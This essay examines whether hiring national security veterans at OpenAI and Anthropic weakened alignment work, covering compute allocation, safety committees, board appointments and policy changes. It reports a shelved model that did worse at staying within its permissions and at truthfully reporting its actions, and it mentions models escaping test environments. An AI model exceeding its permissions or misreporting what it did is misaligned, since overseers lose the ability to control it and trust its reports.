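If security hires crowded out alignment work at a lab, that work should have suffered a loss after they arrived that nothing else explains better. At OpenAI, the largest known loss came before most of the hires.

### The computing power OpenAI promised

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%.

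OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews. Managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Neither is a national security veteran, although McGrew had worked at Palantir, which sells software to intelligence agencies.

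The promise was so vague that a small allocation might have been on schedule. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team should have had 20,000 at a time if it was promised a fifth of them throughout the four years, but only 5,000 if the 20% was a total to be spread evenly over that period. One of Kahn's sources pointed out that OpenAI could even have given the team 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company and was still keeping the promise. In its original announcement, OpenAI did say it expected many teams to contribute, but it gave the purpose as aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety.

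Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the shortage began before Katrina Mulligan reportedly joined in February 2024. A quarrel among OpenAI's founders and a preference for products explain it much better than security hiring.

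### Leike's resignation statement

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. In posts on X he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He also wrote that OpenAI should put much more of its effort into areas including alignment, monitoring and preparedness, but also security and confidentiality.

Leike's list counts against the view that alignment and security are natural rivals. As head of alignment, he wanted more of both and believed that OpenAI was putting products ahead of them. Critics can reply that OpenAI acted on security first. It appointed Nakasone within a month of Leike's resignation, while the roughly 25 remaining members of Superalignment moved to other teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* reported that their work would become part of general safety research.

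OpenAI's leaders had described this change of emphasis before Nakasone joined the board. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by calling for rigorous testing and "world-class security". According to Kahn, their approach relied much more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe. Nakasone's appointment fits a decision the company had already made, which is consistent with selection.

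Alignment researchers kept leaving after he arrived. Fortune (2024) named eight who had gone by August, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment science. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told the magazine that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. If he was right, OpenAI lost nearly half the group in 2024. But Leike complained about products and Kokotajlo about the leadership, and neither blamed security staff. Anthropic gained two of the researchers OpenAI lost, Leike and Schulman.

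| Date | Security appointments at OpenAI | Decisions and events affecting alignment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | – | OpenAI announces Superalignment and the 20% promise |
| November 2023 | – | The board fires Altman, who returns within days |
| February 2024 | Mulligan joins, by one account | – |
| May 2024 | Former officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin agree to advise on safety and security | Leike and Sutskever leave, Superalignment ends, and the board forms a safety committee |
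| June 2024 | Nakasone joins the board and the committee | – |
| July to September 2024 | Sasha Baker joins, by one account | The head of Preparedness changes jobs, Schulman leaves, and the committee loses its staff members |
| August 2025 | Mahairas takes over corporate security | – |
| February 2026 | – | OpenAI closes its Mission Alignment team |
| July and August 2026 | – | After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI pauses some training |
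| September 2026 | – | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, and Paul Christiano joins the safety committee |
| October 2026 | – | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers |
| November 2026 | Driscoll joins | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Teams that closed after Nakasone arrived

OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team took little or nothing from alignment research, and it looks like evidence of crowding out mainly because of the team's name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the team a "support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission and the effects of AI. That work is useful, but it does not make a model do what its makers intend.

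The Preparedness team is a harder case. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported that OpenAI gave the team's founding head, Aleksander Mądry, another research job in July 2024. In February 2026 the company hired a new head, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic. The disputed report that OpenAI broke up the team that July appeared after the Hugging Face break-in, when it would have been strange for security staff to want fewer people testing for cyber risk. Constantin described the company's explanation as streamlining before a stock market listing, which would explain a cut even if veterans played no part in it.

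Two changes at OpenAI fit the crowding-out argument better, though both are small. In December 2025 the company announced an outside council on frontier risks, which would start with cybersecurity, expand to other capabilities later, and advise on the line between useful capability and misuse. That description did not mention misalignment. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objected that this framework mostly covers models offered to customers, while the older Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company. This matters for alignment because a misaligned model can do harm before its release. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond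 what the law required.

### What the safety committee is known to have done

If a security veteran affected alignment at OpenAI, it was most likely through Nakasone's committee. The board formed it on 28 May 2024 with four directors, including Altman, and five staff members. OpenAI (2024) listed the staff as the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and the chief scientist. After a 90-day review, it became a committee of directors only, with the power to delay a release. Jay Peters of The Verge listed its members as Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

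The committee therefore lost its alignment scientist but kept Nakasone, the retired general. Until Christiano arrived two years later, no known member had made a career in alignment. Kolter came closest, as a machine learning professor who had also founded Gray Swan, an AI security company. But the same reform also removed the head of security and Altman, apparently to separate the overseers from the people they oversaw. Nakasone stayed because he was an outside director.

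The best evidence of what the committee does is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for more information before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back.

The committee evidently does more than receive reports, but the testimony contains little about alignment. Kolter did not name the models or give the reasons for the delays, at least in the passages the groups quoted. If one delay happened because a model had lied about its actions, and Nakasone had pressed for that delay, it would be close to the best possible evidence that veterans strengthen alignment work. If both delays concerned hackers, they would show only that the committee takes security seriously. Nobody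 has made public how any member voted.

Most decisions also get made below the committee. A group of OpenAI staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject them under the committee's oversight. The committee's four members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments, or whether it reviewed the Pentagon contract. Without staff, the directors will depend on what managers choose to show them, whatever their earlier careers.

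### The decision not to release GPT-6.1

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved. It was due in October in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, and could do more complex tasks with less help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

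Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. A model that fails the first might delete files from one folder when asked to tidy another. If it also fails the second, it falsely reports that it touched nothing else. These were tests of alignment because either failure can happen without anyone attacking the model.

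The strongest evidence against crowding out at OpenAI is that alignment tests stopped a product the company wanted to sell, more than two years after a former head of the NSA joined the board and with several other veterans in senior posts. OpenAI had also slowed its training in August. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the break-in, and it held back its largest planned training run until smaller ones had produced more evidence of alignment. OpenAI disclosed the hold on that run on 18 August, and Not For Private Gain reports that the run restarted ten days later.

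The evidence that veterans helped is weaker. Jain explained the decision in public, and no report credits Nakasone, the committee or anyone in security. This delay cannot be one of the two Kolter described in his testimony, because he testified four months before it. The Hugging Face break-in probably influenced the decision more than anyone's security background did. It had shown that a model that ignores its limits could lead to police reports and lawsuits, and a release that went wrong two months later would have been hard to defend.

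OpenAI also had something to gain from announcing the decision. The same day, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), in which experts and former government evaluators said both companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own regulation. That may be true, but a company seeking only good publicity had easier ways to get it than giving up a launch. The loss turned out to be moderate, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

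### Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the committee in the same month, bringing expertise in alignment. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, after leaving OpenAI in 2021. The appointment makes him a voting director of the OpenAI Foundation. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* that he was also joining the company's board, but the Foundation described him as a non-voting observer there.

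That detail may explain the timing. To win approval for its restructuring, OpenAI had promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that within a year, by late October 2026, a second director, in addition to Kolter, would sit only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain complained in September that the company had not named anyone, and that the two directors it had added in July sat on both boards. Christiano seems to meet that requirement. OpenAI therefore had to appoint someone by the deadline, but it did not have to choose an alignment researcher, let alone one who says publicly that AI might escape human control within three years, and it had easier choices if it wanted a quiet committee.

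His arrival also shows that a board can seat a general without giving up a seat for alignment, since Nakasone remained a director. But the committee may run short of time for alignment if cyber incidents keep filling its agenda. An early sign would be whether it asks to delay a release because of alignment evidence alone.

### Who has sat on Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to have five members. The company chose the first members itself, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced in 2023 that the original five included Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who had run the intelligence agencies' research arm and worked on technology and security in the White House. The other three, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson, came from charities.

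The trust had a security veteran, Matheny, from the beginning, so describing it as having moved from alignment to security when Richard Fontaine followed Christiano would be too simple. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post evaluating AI. Fontaine joined more than a year later. He did not directly replace Christiano, but he took a seat that another alignment researcher could have had.

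Since then the trustees have chosen people with other kinds of experience. They appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, in January 2026, and he left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July to advise on how AI is changing the economy. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, but his career has been in physics.

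That left four trustees, Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, and one empty seat, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). None of the four is an alignment researcher. As long as a seat is empty, Fontaine is not keeping an alignment researcher out, because the trustees could appoint one now. The better criticism is that they have not done so for two and a half years, and all of them share the blame.

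Anthropic said it chose Fontaine because AI and national security increasingly overlap and because democracies need to keep the lead, a view Dario Amodei said he had long held.

How much any of this affects research depends on how the trust uses its powers. It has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's seven directors. The directors it chose before Fontaine joined included Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, both known for running technology companies. Stockholders can apparently change or overrule the trust in some circumstances, and Anthropic has not published all the terms.

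| Date | Security appointments at Anthropic | Decisions and events affecting alignment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Matheny is one of the first trustees | The first Responsible Scaling Policy promises a pause if safeguards fall behind. Christiano is also a trustee |
| December 2023 to May 2024 | Matheny leaves | Christiano leaves the trust, and Leike joins from OpenAI |
| October 2024 | – | The second version of the policy keeps a commitment to pause |
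| May 2025 | – | ASL-3 protections take effect, with more insiders excluded |
| June to August 2025 | Fontaine and the advisory council arrive. Chhabra is in his post by July | – |
| February 2026 | – | The third version of the policy drops the promise to pause |
| May 2026 | James Baker joins | – |
| July to October 2026 | Stubbs, a defence adviser as well as a physicist, joins the trust | Bernanke joins and Cuéllar leaves |
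| December 2026 | – | The interpretability team changes its priorities |

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is the critics' best evidence, because it came only six to eight months after the appointments. Anthropic made the promise in September 2023 and replaced it with a looser commitment on 24 February 2026. According to TIME, the company would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition would not require them to stop if they thought a rival was a month ahead, even if Anthropic's own tests had gone badly.

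Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic and is its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who has spent much of his career funding and writing about work on AI risk, also publicly defended the change. Neither is a security veteran. Like the argument about China, theirs is that whoever stops will fall behind, but the competitors that concerned Kaplan included American labs.

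One reason in Anthropic's announcement involves security. At the higher risk levels, the old policy would have required the company to protect its weights against the most capable states. Anthropic cited RAND's view that such protection was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. A company that kept the old promise might have had to stop because it could not keep out foreign spies, even if its alignment work was going well. Dropping the promise removed that problem, along with the duty to stop if alignment work was going badly.

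Hiring more veterans earlier seems unlikely to have made the security standard achievable and saved the promise, though their supporters could argue otherwise. The defences RAND had in mind need new hardware and government intelligence, and a few recruits could not have supplied either by February.

Fontaine may have had a say in the change, because the policy then in force required the board to consult the trust before approving one. The trustees' advice is not public, so his position is unknown. Kaplan's argument would have been available without him, and the people who made it had been at the company or close to it for years. Some people suspected a link to Pete Hegseth's demands because the change came out on the day he gave Amodei his deadline over military use, though Hegseth was demanding a contract term and rewriting the whole policy must have taken months.

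Alignment lost some protection at Anthropic after the security appointments, but competition explains the loss better than the appointments do. The loss came from weaker company promises. No published figures show that Anthropic's alignment researchers had fewer colleagues or less computing power afterwards.

### A shorter horizon for interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus less on its long-term ambition of explaining networks completely and more on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were doing better. Anthropic was already building monitors on these tools, though Lindsey did not think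 them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The team remained an alignment team and gave a technical reason for preferring monitoring and quick results, though that preference might suggest the influence of security people. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had made much the same move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They too had found that complete explanations were hard to get and wanted problems on which they could measure progress. If two labs make the same change and only one of them has hired prominent security veterans, the research itself is the more likely cause.

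The new direction could still weaken alignment work in the long run. Eighteen months is a short time for basic research, and the monitors may stop working on models that represent their plans differently. That would be a mistake about how to do alignment research, and a lab without national security veterans could make it too.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Comparing OpenAI with the other frontier labs adds evidence that one company's history cannot provide, but the comparison is rough because there does not seem to be a published count of veterans at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI to set beside Jacobin's count of more than a dozen at OpenAI. The most senior veteran at the other labs is probably Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. She joined Meta's board in April 2025 and became its president and vice chairman in January 2026, which gives her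 far more power at Meta than Nakasone has at OpenAI. Whether xAI has a similar figure depends on whether one counts people recruited by SpaceX, which bought the lab in 2026 and had earlier recruited Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired general who had led US Northern Command. Google DeepMind does not appear to have anyone of similar prominence.

The Future of Life Institute grades the labs in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing a loss of control. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers. Scores follow the American GPA scale, with 4 as the top score.

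| Lab | Best-known security veteran | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fontaine, trustee | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | Nakasone, director | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | None as prominent | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | O'Shaughnessy, at SpaceX | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Meta | Powell McCormick, then a director | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |

The two labs that hired the most veterans had the best grades, which would be surprising if veterans ruined safety work. But Anthropic was known for its safety research long before it hired any veterans, so the grades do not show that veterans improved safety work either. The changes over time are also inconclusive. Google DeepMind, which had the fewest prominent veterans, improved most, by 0.32, followed by OpenAI. These changes cover only five months, and the institute revised some of its indicators between the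 editions.

The index also measures alignment only in part. A lab can raise its grade by publishing a whistleblower policy but gets no credit for good research it keeps secret. No company scored above a D in existential safety, the area closest to alignment. The experts therefore thought every lab was badly prepared for a loss of control, whether or not it had hired generals. They graded the labs before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's new policy and the shelving of GPT-6.1, any of which might have changed the grades.

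Testimony in Musk's lawsuit also placed OpenAI above xAI, as the grades do. Questioned by OpenAI's own lawyers, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted that its approach was better than xAI's but called this a "speculative opinion", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

A count of research papers would measure output more directly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorts them into nine approaches. Together, the three companies published between two and three of these papers a month. The period ends a month after Nakasone's appointment and almost a year before Fontaine's, so the count is a good baseline for the years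 before the main security hires.

Researchers could apply the same categories to the papers published since. If OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen behind Google DeepMind in alignment papers but kept pace in work on misuse, the critics would have their first real quantitative evidence. But the count could miss research that the labs keep secret, and the labs have all grown so much that a steady number of papers would mean a falling share of their work.
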